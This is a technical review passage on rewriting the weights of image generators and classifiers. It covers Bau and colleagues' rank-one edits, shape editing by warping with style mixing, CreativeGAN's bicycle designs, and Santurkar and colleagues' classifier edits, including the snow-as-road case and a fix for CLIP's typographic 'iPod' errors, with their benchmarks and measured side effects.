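The workers preferred the smile edit to fine-tuning in 91.3% of judgments, to the unrestricted edit in 93.2% and to copied pixels in 90.2%. They split almost evenly between the edited and unedited faces, choosing the original 50.9% of the time. That is a good result, but it partly reflects how small the edit was. Most of the faces were already smiling, and an edit that changed nothing would also have scored 50%.

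The spire edit reduced realism more noticeably, and the workers preferred the original church in 63.8% of judgments. They still preferred the edit to fine-tuning in 72.9% of judgments and to copying in 91.1%. The unrestricted edit did better here than it had on faces, and the workers found it more realistic in 38.1% of judgments. The workers did not rate the tree edit, because trees growing out of towers were not expected to look realistic.

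Pixel copying did worst on realism in the spire edit, even though its LPIPS outside the domes was only 0.08. It could place a spire roughly where the dome had been, but the result did not look like part of the building. A generator produces the whole image at once, so the new object is more likely to match the lighting and the wall below. LPIPS does not measure that difference because the edited region is masked out.

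### Removing watermarks

Some of the church photographs used for training had stock-photo watermarks, and the generator learned to draw them. In 1,000 generated images, Bau and colleagues counted 64 watermarks in the middle of the picture and 26 lines of text at the bottom.

They first tried switching off units. They marked the text in ten generated images and ranked the units by how closely their activity matched the marked areas. Switching off the top 30 removed all the watermarks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 left 4 at the bottom and began to alter the churches.

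They then made a rank-one edit, using the same ten images as context. The goal was one image in which switching off the 30 units had removed a watermark. The edit left no visible watermarks in 1,000 images and made few changes to the churches. They had expected only a loose imitation of the 30-unit result, because the edit could change the weights in only one direction.

The division between rule and goal helps explain this. The borrowed image supplied only the appearance of a place without text. The ten marked images, which included marks in the middle and at the bottom, defined what counted as text. The 30-unit method's failures at the bottom of other pictures were not part of the example, so the new edit was not trained to copy them.

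A direction can also be more selective than a set of units. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A responds with strength 2 to text and 1 to stone, while unit B responds with 0 to text and 1 to stone. Switching off A removes its contribution to the text, but also to every stone wall. A direction that subtracts B's response from A's gives 2 for text and 0 for stone, so an edit along it changes the text and leaves the stone alone. If the stored keys are the layer's responses to text and stone, with stone occurring any number of times, the formula $C^{-1}k_*$ gives exactly this direction.

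In the real layer, the direction can use every input unit, including those that respond weakly to the text at the bottom. An editor who switches off units must either leave such a unit on or lose everything else it does.

Both explanations fit the method, but Bau and colleagues did not test them separately. They also report fewer measurements for this edit than for the domes, and no LPIPS score. Finding no marks in 1,000 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

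### Reversing the link between windows and reflections

The edits so far change what the generator draws at the marked places, but a rule can also connect two distant parts of an image. In a kitchen generator made with Progressive GAN, adding a bright window to a wall makes reflections appear on shiny tabletops across the room, and removing the window makes them fade. Bau and colleagues tried to reverse this rule so that windows would darken the tables.

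The reflection edit needed a different way to specify the goal because there was no object to copy. The researchers generated 15 kitchens, each with the window units switched on and then off, keeping the scene otherwise the same. A user then marked areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed between the two versions. The new target reversed what the generator had drawn, with dark surfaces in the version with windows and bright ones in the version without.

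Gradient descent adjusted the weights of one layer toward these targets. Every ten steps, the program reduced the accumulated change to rank one, keeping the single direction that captured most of it.

A change along one direction can brighten one kitchen and darken another. In a simplified case, the features at a tabletop contain a signal $s$, which is $+1$ if the room has a bright window and $-1$ if it does not, and the layer adds $s$ to the brightness of the table. An edit that adds $-2s$ makes the total contribution $-s$, so the table gets darker when there is a window and brighter when there isn't. A single direction is enough because the edit depends on only one signal.

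The edited generator behaves this way in the published images. Antonio Torralba, the project's senior researcher, said in MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* that this suggested associations learned from data can be found and reversed.

The only evidence for this edit is example images. Bau and colleagues did not report in how many kitchens the reversal worked or how much else changed. In the examples, they added the windows by switching on units, as they had for the 15 training pairs. This is a narrower test than comparing kitchens that the generator draws with and without windows without this intervention.

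The edit also has less theoretical protection than the others because its direction came from fitting the 15 pairs rather than from $C^{-1}k_*$. Nothing in the procedure steered the change away from the keys that the layer uses most. Restricting the edit to one direction still limits the damage, but does not make that direction harmless.

### Gaps in the tests

Bau acknowledged in his thesis that the method can change only some specific kinds of rules. MIT News also reported that some rules appeared to be "edit-proof" and that some attempted changes had failed. The experiments support a narrower claim than the one on the project's website, where Bau and colleagues wrote that a user can change one rule dramatically to fit any goal while the rest of the model's behavior stays essentially the same.

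Bau's talk includes one difficult case, an attempt to put a door in the sky above a rooftop. In the earlier unit experiments, which used a Progressive GAN, switching on door units in the sky had produced no door. Without a list of all the edits the team tried, readers can't estimate how often a new one would work.

The evaluation also did not measure side effects on particular objects. The LPIPS scores average over everything outside the edited region, so the church edits could have altered doors, windows or people unnoticed. The segmentation network that counted dome pixels could have counted these objects too in the same 10,000 images.

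Later research on text-to-image models found large losses of this kind. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for removing a concept from Stable Diffusion. Some methods train the model further, and others calculate new weights directly. The researchers' prompts named 79 everyday objects, alone and with attributes such as size and color, and they used CLIP to check whether the requested object appeared.

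Accuracy on concepts the model was supposed to keep fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method. The damage was worst for concepts close to the erased one. Erasing "red car", for example, also affected red buses. These methods remove concepts from a different type of model, so the figures don't carry over to the church generator. But they suggest checking the concepts closest to the edited one for damage, which for the dome edits could be rounded arches or round towers.

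Repeated editing also remained untested. Bau's slides show a church generator after three successive edits, which removed text, added people in front of buildings and replaced tower tops with trees. The pictures look as intended, but the slides give no measurements. These edits are also fairly easy to combine, because text, crowds and towers look so different that their keys probably overlap little. Editing domes, then spires, then chimneys would be a harder test.

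*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested several editing methods on language models over 10,000 successive fact edits. With methods that ignored earlier edits, the weights kept growing and the model's general language ability dropped substantially within a few hundred edits. Methods that accounted for earlier edits held up longer but could still deteriorate after thousands.

This problem matters little to a designer who wants three changes to a church generator, but it would matter to someone who plans to correct a generator continually. It persists in newer image models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) criticizes earlier removal methods for scaling poorly to several concepts or to successive removals.

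### Unusual bicycles

Generators tend to imitate common examples, which is a drawback for designers looking for new ideas. In an early test of the method outside the original team, *CreativeGAN* (Rashad, Ahmed and Heyrani Nobari, 2021) applied rewriting to engineering design, spreading rare features of bicycles to ordinary ones. It also automated the copy, paste and context steps, so nobody had to search thousands of pictures by hand.

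They trained StyleGAN2 on images from a collection of 4,775 bicycle designs and generated 1,000 bicycles. A program then scored how unusual each one was by passing its image through a network trained on ImageNet and measuring how far the image's features were from those of the 50 most similar designs in the collection. The new parts came from the 20 highest-scoring bicycles.

To find the part that made a bicycle unusual, the program repeated the calculation for each pixel and compared the resulting map with the outlines of seven parts, such as the frame, the handle and the saddle, which a separate segmentation network had drawn. For copying, it selected the part that overlapped most with the map. For the context, it picked five other generated bicycles at random and marked the same part on each. The edits had rank 15, in layer 6 for frames and layer 8 for handles, which the researchers chose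 by looking at the results.

The edited generators drew the unusual frames on bicycles with different saddles and handles, adapting the frame to fit. The average novelty score, measured on 10,000 images per edit, rose in all seven edits. A second measure, which compares the images directly but covered only 100 of them per edit, rose in six edits and fell in one.

These scores are weak evidence that the edits worked as intended, because the novelty score comes from an anomaly detector. Damage such as a bent wheel can raise the score just as a new frame can, since both make a bicycle unlike the designs in the collection. Rashad and colleagues did not separately measure changes outside the edited part.

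Looking at the images, they found that handle edits left the rest of the bicycle almost unchanged, while frame edits often distorted the wheels slightly. One frame with very unusual proportions led to distorted frames and missing saddles. They suspect the generator does not represent frames and wheels separately, so changing one affects the other, while a handle has fewer connections to the rest of the bicycle.

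The method doesn't check whether a bicycle could be built or ridden. Rashad and colleagues relied on the original training to keep the designs useful, and an edit that moves the generator away from its training data weakens that safeguard.

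## Changing the shapes an image generator draws

Users can't copy and paste a shape that the generator never draws, such as a cat with a rabbit's face or a car with square tires. Wang and colleagues therefore let the user warp a few generated pictures into the desired shape, then train the generator's weights to reproduce the warped versions.

### Dragging points

The editing program shows the user randomly generated images. On each one, the user clicks a point, such as the tip of a cat's ear, and drags it to a new position. The Moving Least Squares algorithm uses a few of these movements to smoothly warp the whole image, much as pulling on a rubber sheet moves the area around the fingers. The user skips images in which something hides the part being edited. Five to ten warped images are enough for one edit.

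Changing a shape requires more of a layer than swapping an object. To lengthen a cat's ear, the generator has to draw fur just above the old tip, where it used to draw background. The layer must return ear features for background right above an ear and leave other background unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tried to change shapes with the 2020 rewriting method. They marked the regions to be warped, used the keys there to compute the directions in which the weights could change, and searched for weights that would reproduce the warped images. The shapes hardly changed, whether they allowed one direction or 50. They attribute this to the method's objective, which was designed for copy and paste. But their version already optimized the weights to match the warped images, so fixing the directions in advance is a likelier cause.

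Another option is to leave the weights alone and search for a latent code whose image matches the warped one. This works if the generator can already draw that image. Wang and colleagues tried it on a drastically warped image, starting from the original image's code, and the best match only had bigger eyes. Changing the weights reproduced the warp, because there are far more weights to adjust than numbers in a latent code.

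Their objective compares finished images:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(z_i;\theta'),\ T_i(G(z_i;\theta))\big)$$

Here $G(z_i;\theta)$ is the original generator's image for latent code $z_i$, $T_i$ is the user's warp of that image, and $\theta'$ are the new weights. The comparison covers the whole image, so a change to the cat's fur or the wall behind it counts as an error, just as a missing warp does. Only the parts of the training images that the user left in place protect the generator's other associations, since this method has no matrix $C$ to do so.

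### Many training images from ten warps

With only ten images to match, the generator overfits. It reproduces the ten warps well but often draws blurry ears or noses in new pictures. More warped examples might solve this, but users would have to make hundreds or thousands of them.

Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the examples by style mixing, a feature of StyleGAN generators. These generators feed the latent code into every layer separately. The code in the early layers mostly determines shape and pose, and the code in the later layers mostly determines color and texture. An early code from one image can therefore be combined with a late code from another. If the late code changes, a ginger cat may turn gray, but its ears stay where they were, so the user's warp still fits. The objective becomes

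$$\min_{\theta'}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\Big[\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(z_i,z_t;\theta'),\ T_i(G(z_i,z_t;\theta))\big)\Big]$$

where $z_i$ stays fixed in the early layers and training draws a new random $z_t$ for the later ones at each step. A typical run takes 2,000 steps with eight images each, so ten warps can supply up to 16,000 different training pictures.

The method adds no new shapes or poses, because each warp fits only the layout the user drew it for. It also depends on the generator keeping shape and texture separate. If a new texture code shifted the ear slightly, the warp would land in the wrong place.

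### One layer or all of them

The edit can be restricted to one layer $j$, with a low-rank change to its weights:

$$W'_j=W_j+UV$$

If the layer has $n$ input and $m$ output features, $U$ is an $m\times r$ matrix and $V$ an $r\times n$ matrix, so the change has rank at most $r$. Bau and colleagues used the same form but computed the input directions beforehand from the selected keys and $C$. Here gradient descent finds both $U$ and $V$, so the rank limit restricts how many directions the edit can use but not which ones.

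Wang and colleagues used rank $r=50$ for most results. At rank 1 or 5, the cats' ears did not change sharply enough. Ranks above 50 helped little, and for horses the unrestricted layer did slightly worse. A rank-50 edit takes about 0.6 MB, compared with 4 MB for a whole layer and 60 MB for the full generator.

They tested eight edits on generators built with StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2. Four edits were on cats, two on horses and two on houses. Each edit had ten warped images for training and five others for validation and testing. The table gives the LPIPS between the edited generator's image and the hand-warped one, first inside the region the user changed and then in the rest of the image. Lower scores are better.

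| Weights trained | Style mixing | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.43 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.15 |
| All | Yes | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.06 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| One layer | No | 0.39 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.13 |
| One layer | Yes | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.31 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.11 |
| One layer, rank 50 | No | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.37 / 0.12 | 0.39 / 0.14 |
| One layer, rank 50 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.11 |

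With style mixing, training one layer works about as well as training all of them. Without style mixing, fewer free weights gave a better match in the edited region, as expected if the problem is overfitting. But the rank-50 edits then changed the rest of the cat and horse pictures more than full training did. Low rank alone therefore does little to protect the rest of the image, although the single-layer runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher, which makes the comparison less reliable.

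The strong result for training all the weights seems to contradict the 2020 experiments, in which fine-tuning the whole generator changed few domes and altered much else. Both projects compared finished images with a perceptual distance. Style mixing explains part of the difference, since adding it moved full training from worst to best of the three options in the edited region. But even without style mixing, full training changed the rest of the cat and horse pictures very little. A plausible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained on ten before-and-after pairs, which also show what should stay the same, while the 2020 baseline had one pasted example. The generators and the kinds of edit also differed, and no experiment separates these causes.

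### Which layer holds the shape

In all three generators, the second convolution worked best for coarse changes, such as giving cats rabbit faces, and the ninth worked best for changes to parts, such as curled ears or roofs. Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko had already found much the same order in StyleGAN2 in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing* (2020). They searched the weights of one layer at a time, without any user examples, for directions with a consistent visible effect. Early layers changed the overall geometry, middle layers changed parts (such as the size of a car's wheels), and the last layers changed color.

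Wang and colleagues also used later layers when they extended their method to color. The user paints some areas and marks others to preserve, and the training loss penalizes errors in both. After an edit that made cats' eyes red, the pupils and the glints of light remained.

Other research supports the view that changing a small part of a generator can be enough. In *StyleDomain*, Alanov, Titov and colleagues (2022) retrained a StyleGAN2 face generator to draw dogs or cats. Training all 30.3 million weights gave a Fréchet Inception Distance of 20.3 for dogs. Training only the small layers that pass the latent code to each convolution gave 70.1, but adding a compact change to a single convolutional block lowered it to 18.6, with 5.1 million weights. With only ten cat pictures, the smaller version scored better than the full one, at 38.40 against 51.38. These scores don't measure whether the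 generator kept anything it had originally learned.

*Generative Fields* (2025) found that changes of pose and expression in StyleGAN2 depended mainly on a few convolution channels, which is a possible reason. However, the generator can already make those changes, and drawing a cat with a rabbit's face may need more channels.

### Comparison with other methods

The obvious alternative is few-shot GAN training, which continues the original training with the ten warped images as the new "real" pictures. Wang and colleagues tested four such methods, including CDC, which is designed to preserve the differences among the original generator's images. They also tested StyleGAN-NADA, which uses CLIP to steer a generator toward a text or a set of images, and CATs, a network that finds matching points in two pictures and so can transfer a warp from one to the other. The scores are again LPIPS inside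 and outside the edited region.

| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot training (CDC) | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.54 |
| StyleGAN-NADA, given images | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.54 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| 2020 rewriting, rank 50 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.06 | 0.58 / 0.20 |
| Transferring warps with CATs | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.41 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.19 |
| Training on warps, rank 50 | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.11 |

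Few-shot training changed the colors and textures of the whole picture. It rewards the generator for images that resemble the ten examples as a group, but doesn't require each new image to stay close to its earlier version. Adding style mixing helped most of the few-shot methods, but their LPIPS outside the edited region was still at least 0.39. *Few-Shot Generative Model Adaption via Identity Injection and Preservation* (2026) still criticizes existing methods for failing to balance faithfulness to the new examples with varied output.

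CATs did better on cats and worse on horses and houses, whose sizes and layouts vary more. CATs also has to align every new picture with all ten examples, while an edited generator draws the new shape in a single pass.

LPIPS could favor training on warps because it was also that method's training objective. But training on warps also beat every few-shot method on pixel error and the distance between object outlines. A bigger limitation is that the test used at most 40 held-out images for all eight edits.

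Accuracy improved as the number of warped examples rose from one to ten, but most of the gain came from the first four. When Wang and colleagues trained on ten random subsets of five cat examples, the average pixel score (peak signal-to-noise ratio, higher is better) in the edited region was 11.71, against 11.83 for all ten examples. Warping the same images by hand again also made little difference. Users can therefore stop at about five examples for this kind of edit, although training on them takes 20 to 40 minutes, compared with eight seconds for a copy-and-paste edit.

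### Adding edits together

Edits made separately from the same generator can be combined by adding their weight changes:

$$\theta'_{\text{new}}=\theta+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(\theta'_k-\theta)$$

Here $\theta'_k$ are the weights after edit $k$, and $\alpha_k$ sets that edit's strength. A user moves one slider per edit and sees the result within seconds. Wang and colleagues combined a rabbit-face edit with a curly-ear edit, and the new generator drew cats with both. Intermediate slider settings gave smooth transitions, even though the original generator draws neither shape.

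They judged the combinations by eye and did not measure how much of each edit was lost. Their example is also favorable because the two edits changed different weights. The rabbit faces came from the second convolution and the curly ears from the ninth. Two edits to the same layer could interfere with each other, as repeated rewriting edits can.

Alanov and colleagues later found that adding up the changes for several drawing styles gave a mixture of those styles, and that changes learned on faces also worked on generators of dogs and cats. For models that combine images and text, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of such sums to "weight disentanglement", meaning that each change affects the model mainly on its own task. *Domain Expansion of Image Generators* (2023) finds directions in the latent space that have no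 visible effect and trains the generator to use each one for a new kind of image. This makes room for hundreds of new kinds without adding changes together.

### Where warping fails

Some edits fail because of how the generator represents the parts of an object. Wang and colleagues warped only the left ear in ten cat pictures, and the edited generator couldn't reproduce the change. When they hid the right half of every picture during training, both ears changed. The generator apparently draws the two ears with shared features, so an edit to one either spreads to the other or fails. This helps users who want to change both ears, but not those who want to change only one.

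An edit meant to turn house windows into hourglasses changed only a few of them, possibly because windows vary so much in style and shape. A star added to cats' foreheads appeared in the right place but was blurred. Adding an object seems to need copy and paste, while reshaping one seems to need warping.

Pan, Tewari and colleagues (2023), in *Drag Your GAN*, raise a different objection, that nothing in the method ensures realistic results. Their program, DragGAN, also lets the user drag points, but it changes the latent code rather than the weights. At each step it adjusts the code so that the features around the point shift slightly toward the target, then finds the point's new position by matching features. An edit takes 30 to 200 steps, which usually takes seconds. In one example, the edit opens a lion's mouth and shows teeth that weren't visible before.

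Dragging points by searching latent codes suits someone who wants to edit one picture and keep it plausible. But because the weights don't change, each new picture needs its own dragging, and the result has to be something the generator can already draw. The search can also change things the user didn't mean to edit. When Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried point dragging on a generator of 3D objects in *ToW3D*, moving one part could turn a car into a different type of vehicle. Adding steps that pull the rest of the object back toward the original lowered the average LPIPS from 0.126 to 0.076.

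The same latent edit can also apply to many images. Vinod (2025), in *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models*, pastes an attribute such as eyeglasses onto up to ten face pictures, converts the pictures with and without the attribute into latent codes, and finds the main direction of the differences between the codes. Adding this direction to another face's code gives that face glasses. Like DragGAN, the method depends on what the generator can already draw.

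Learning from before-and-after pairs has since spread to text-to-image models. Jones, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair*, learn an artistic style from one pair, using low-rank weight changes like $UV$. They train separate changes for style and content, so that the model can apply the style without copying the subject of the example.

Generalizing to new shapes remains harder. *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (2026) trained a single low-rank change on a few pairs of sketches and finished glyphs. The change worked on new sketches from the same style family but failed on other kinds of structures. Training on a corpus with more varied shapes, together with a shared low-rank change for geometry, raised the score on unfamiliar structures to 0.94. Style mixing varies only color and texture, so a warp learned from ten cats may also fail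 on a cat with a very different pose or build.

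## Rewriting a classifier's prediction rules from one example

An image classifier doesn't produce images, so a user can't show it the desired result by pasting or warping its output. Santurkar and colleagues instead edit the input. They change one concept in a copy of a photograph, run both versions through the classifier, and rewrite a single layer so that it produces nearly the same features for the changed version as for the original. Each such pair of images is an exemplar, and each of their two case studies used only one exemplar.

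The method targets spurious associations like the cow classifier's dependence on grass. The main example in the project's blog post, *Editing a Classifier*, is a classifier that relies on roads to recognize cars and so may miss a car on snow.

### Making wooden wheels count as wheels

Suppose a classifier recognizes cars partly by their wheels and fails to recognize a car with wooden wheels. The editor takes a photograph of a car with ordinary wheels and makes a copy with a wooden texture over the wheels. The two pictures are otherwise identical, so each location in one corresponds to the same location in the other.

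The editor then picks a layer and runs the altered picture up to it. The features entering the layer at the wheels are the keys, which represent "wooden wheel". Next, the editor runs the original picture through the layer. The features leaving it at the same places are the values, which represent "wheel". The editor then changes the layer's weights, with the same kind of rank-one update as in generators, until the keys for wooden wheels produce the values for ordinary ones.

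The update compares features with features and never uses the label "car". It can work without the label because two images with identical features after some layer get identical results from every later layer, and so the same final scores. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) call this "output collision" in *Edit at your own risk*. The edit brings the two images close to having identical features.

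Because the edit doesn't use the label, it isn't specific to cars, and it should also help with scooters and trucks that have wooden wheels, provided their keys resemble the car's. For the same reason, the edit can only restore the classifier's prediction on the original picture. If the classifier already mislabels the car with ordinary wheels, a perfect edit gives the car with wooden wheels the same wrong label.

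Features are less local in a classifier than in a generator, which affects how cleanly this works. In a generator, the features at one location mostly determine the patch of the image drawn there. In a classifier, features in later layers depend on larger areas of the input. In VGG16, the network in the first case study, each location after the last convolution depends on a square of 196 by 196 pixels, and the whole input is 224 by 224. A late key for "wooden wheel" therefore also contains information about much of the car around it, and covering the wheels with wood also changes features well outside them.

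### Networks with skip connections

The second case study used a ResNet, a classifier whose skip connections carry features around groups of layers. If $h$ is a group's input and $F(h)$ is what its convolutions compute, the group outputs $h+F(h)$.

A skip connection can bypass an edit. Suppose one feature has the value 3 for an ordinary wheel and 1 for a wooden one, and the group's convolutions compute $F(3)=2$, so the group returns $3+2=5$ for the ordinary wheel. If an editor rewrites an early convolution in the group so that the later ones return 2 for the wooden wheel too, the group still returns $1+2=3$ rather than 5, because the skip connection adds the wooden wheel's original value of 1.

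The last convolution before the addition can make up for this. Its target is the output the editor wants minus what the skip connection will add, here $5-1=4$. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only layers that come just before a skip connection rejoins the main path, which leaves eight to choose from in ResNet-18 and sixteen in ResNet-50.

### Treating snow as road

In the first case study, Santurkar and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy of a VGG16 trained on ImageNet on vehicles in snow. They collected test photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with "on snow". The test covered seven classes, with about 20 photographs each, except for traffic lights, which had nine.

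The exemplar came from an eighth class, police van. The researchers took an ImageNet picture from that class, marked the road by hand and covered it with a snow texture, so the keys represented snow and the values represented road. After the edit, accuracy rose across the Flickr classes, although the edit used no real photograph of a snowy road and no example from the tested classes. Fine-tuning the classifier on the same picture corrected none of its mistakes.

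The test used only about 130 photographs. In a class of 20, a single photograph changes accuracy by 5 percentage points, and for traffic lights it changes accuracy by 11. The size of the gain in any one class therefore means little, and the stronger evidence is that the gains appeared across classes.

An edit that turns snow into road could harm classes for which snow is good evidence, such as skis or snowplows, because it removes that evidence. Santurkar and colleagues checked 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow and found that accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. This is a much better check than overall accuracy, which three extra errors among ImageNet's 50,000 test images would lower by only 0.006 points. The sample is still small, and if exactly three images were harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3.5%.

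Yang and colleagues classify the snow and wooden-wheel edits as adaptation to a new environment, where they expect problems from keys outside the span of the stored keys. This problem is unlikely for snow, since about one in 200 ImageNet test images contains it. The objection is stronger for things that rarely appear in the training set.

They also argue that a single picture gives a poor estimate of a new environment. The expected error in the key shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so an environment with more variety needs more of them. One snow texture under one van can't represent slush, tire tracks and snow at dusk. In the Flickr results, one exemplar was enough to help, but more might have helped further.

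### Treating "iPod" as blank paper

The second case study dealt with the typographic attack on CLIP. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced it on the ResNet-50 version by sticking a handwritten "iPod" note on six household objects, which CLIP then labeled as iPods. They meant their edit to make the layer return the features of blank paper when it receives the features of the word "iPod".

They tried two exemplars, a real photograph of a teapot with the note on it and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with an "iPod" label pasted on. The clean version of each had a blank patch in place of the writing. Either exemplar alone fixed all the errors on the test objects. The can-opener result is more impressive because the edit carried over from a computer-made label on an unrelated object to handwriting on paper in real photographs.

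Fine-tuning on the same material also corrected some of the mistakes, but Santurkar and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by shifting the scores of whole classes. Lowering the score for "iPod" on every image stops the model from labelling teapots as iPods, but it also makes the model miss real iPods, and accuracy on iPods fell in some runs. In other runs, the model began to assign the fine-tuning label to other objects.

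Six objects are too few to show that the edit works reliably. An edit that failed on a third of all objects would still have nearly a one in eleven chance of succeeding on all six. More importantly, the edit covers only one word. The exemplar pairs "iPod" with blank paper and contains no information about "trash" or "meow", and an attacker can easily change the word. The edit would help against other words only to the extent that their keys overlap with those of "iPod".

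An editor could make a separate edit for each word, but repeated edits to one layer interfere with each other. The editor could instead use examples with many different words and look for the direction they share. If that direction represented writing in general, the edit would protect against every note, but the model would also lose its ability to read.

### A benchmark made by changing textures

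Two case studies can't show how often the method works, and collecting new photographs for each possible edit would take too long. Santurkar and colleagues therefore generated test cases automatically, changing the same concept across many classes at once.

First, a segmentation network marks where a given concept, such as a road, a tree or a wheel, appears in the images of an existing dataset. The researchers kept only detections that passed set thresholds. Then a style-transfer model repaints only the marked region with a new texture. Style transfer applies the look of one picture, such as its colors and grain, to the content of another. The researchers collected eight styles, including wood, fur, gravel, graffiti, snowy ground and colorful flowers.

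Each editing task pairs a concept with a style, such as wheels with wood. The classifier gets some of the repainted images wrong, and the editor gets a few exemplars, all from one class, to correct it. If the edit has changed how the layer handles wooden wheels in general, errors should also fall in all the other classes with wheels. The researchers held out some of the texture pictures for each style, so the classifier had to handle wood with a different grain and color from that in the exemplars. They split the evaluation images 30–70 into validation and test sets.

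The score is the share of errors that the edit corrects:

$$\text{errors corrected}=\frac{N_{\text{pre}}-N_{\text{post}}}{N_{\text{pre}}}\times 100\%$$

Here $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the numbers of repainted images the classifier gets wrong before and after the edit. If it mislabels 50 images with wooden wheels before an edit and 38 after, the score is $12/50=24\%$. The score is negative when an edit causes more errors than it fixes. For example, leaving 60 of these images wrong would score $-20\%$. The score measures only the net change, so an edit that fixes 20 images and causes 8 new errors also scores 24%.

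To limit unintended changes, Santurkar and colleagues allowed accuracy on ordinary images to fall by at most 0.25%. Because this limit applies to the average, the damage can still be concentrated in a few classes. On ImageNet it allows 125 extra errors, enough to misclassify every test image in two classes, which have 50 images each. The limit also doesn't measure harm to repainted images.

### Why fine-tuning adds errors in other classes

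The comparison included two kinds of fine-tuning on the repainted images with their correct labels. Local fine-tuning changes one layer, and global fine-tuning changes that layer and all later ones.

Editing and fine-tuning both did reasonably well on new images from the class that supplied the exemplars. On other classes, however, editing from three exemplars often cut errors by over 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually added errors.

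A simplified classifier with three classes shows how this can happen. Each class's score is a sum of evidence. A van's parts add 2 to "van", a bus's parts add 3 to "bus", and skis add 2 to "ski". Road adds 1 to both "van" and "bus", and snow adds 2.5 to "ski". The single training picture is a van on snow. The table gives the two highest scores for each photograph.

| Photograph | Before | After mapping snow to road | After fine-tuning on the van |
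|---|---|---|---|
| Van on snow | ski 2.5, van 2 (wrong) | van 3, bus 1 (right) | van 6, ski 2.5 (right) |
| Bus on snow | bus 3, ski 2.5 (right) | bus 4, van 1 (right) | van 4, bus 3 (wrong) |
| Skis on snow | ski 4.5, van 0 (right) | ski 2, van 1 (right) | ski 4.5, van 4 (right) |

After the edit, snow no longer contributes to "ski" and instead contributes to both vehicle classes as road does. This corrects the van's classification and makes the bus less likely to be misclassified, even though the examples used for the edit didn't include a bus.

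Fine-tuning only has to raise the score for "van" on a snowy picture, and the quickest way is to make snow count as evidence for vans. In the table, this adds 4 to "van" wherever there is snow. The change is larger than necessary because the usual training objective keeps rewarding a wider lead after the label is right. The classifier then labels the bus on snow, which it used to get right, as a van. Training on more vans in snow would not prevent this, because every image would be labeled "van" and none would penalize the shortcut.

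In the table, editing also cuts the skis' lead from 4.5 points to 1, although they keep their label. A less typical photograph of skis could be misclassified, and the three extra errors among the 246 snow images could have arisen this way.

*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) supports part of this explanation. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a classifier on some of its classes drastically reduces its ability to recognize the rest. The paper traced this loss to the scale of the class scores, and found that fine-tuning often improved recognition of the other classes when the scores were well calibrated. In the simplified classifier, the evidence for "bus" remains after fine-tuning, but the score for "van" is now higher.

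If the same holds for training on three images from a single class, correcting the scores after fine-tuning might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. But a single correction per class would not fix every error. In the example, the "van" score is too high only on snowy pictures, so lowering it enough to classify the bus correctly would make the model misclassify some vans on ordinary roads.

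### Layers, exemplars and masks

The benchmark gives a number for every edit, which allowed Santurkar and colleagues to vary one part of the method at a time.

Editing worked better in deeper layers, both on the exemplars' own class and on other classes. This makes sense because later features are closer to whole concepts such as "road", while earlier ones respond to edges and textures that many concepts share. Local fine-tuning also improved with depth on the exemplars' own class, but it tended to get worse on other classes. Using more exemplars improved editing on all classes, but it improved fine-tuning only on the exemplars' own class and made it worse on the others.

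When Bau and colleagues rewrote generators, they set new target values only at the locations the user had marked with a mask. For classifiers, somewhat unexpectedly, it worked better to set targets across the whole image, with every location in the altered image required to produce the value from the same location in the original.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the additional places limit unwanted changes. Where the picture shows no snow or wood, the key and the value hardly differ between the two versions, so the target is close to the layer's existing output. Without those places, the search for new weights would not directly penalize changes there. A second explanation is that late features depend on large areas of the picture. If a wooden wheel also changes the features at the car door, a target at the door helps to undo that change, while a target limited to the wheel would not.

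Whole-image targets also remove the need for a mask during the edit itself. But someone still has to mark the road or the wheel to repaint it, unless pairs of altered and unaltered pictures already exist.

### Later tests of the same edits

Brown and colleagues reused the snow exemplars and the texture benchmark to study whether edits make a classifier more fragile. They built 136 editing tasks from 17 concepts and the 8 styles, applied them to a VGG16 and a vision transformer, and tested the edited models on images with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. *Editing a Classifier* and the original experiments had measured accuracy only on clean and repainted images.

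Editing tended to make the models less robust. For VGG16, rewriting lost less accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures than training the same layer toward the same targets without restricting the direction of the change, at every strength of corruption. An edit can therefore pass a test on ordinary photographs and still make a classifier less accurate on blurry ones, but restricting the direction limits the loss.

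Brown and colleagues also tried limiting the rank without using $C$, much as Wang and colleagues did when changing shapes. They conclude that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the limit on rank alone. The matrix $C$ still seems to help, because edits made without it held up less well when the edited concept itself appeared in corrupted images.

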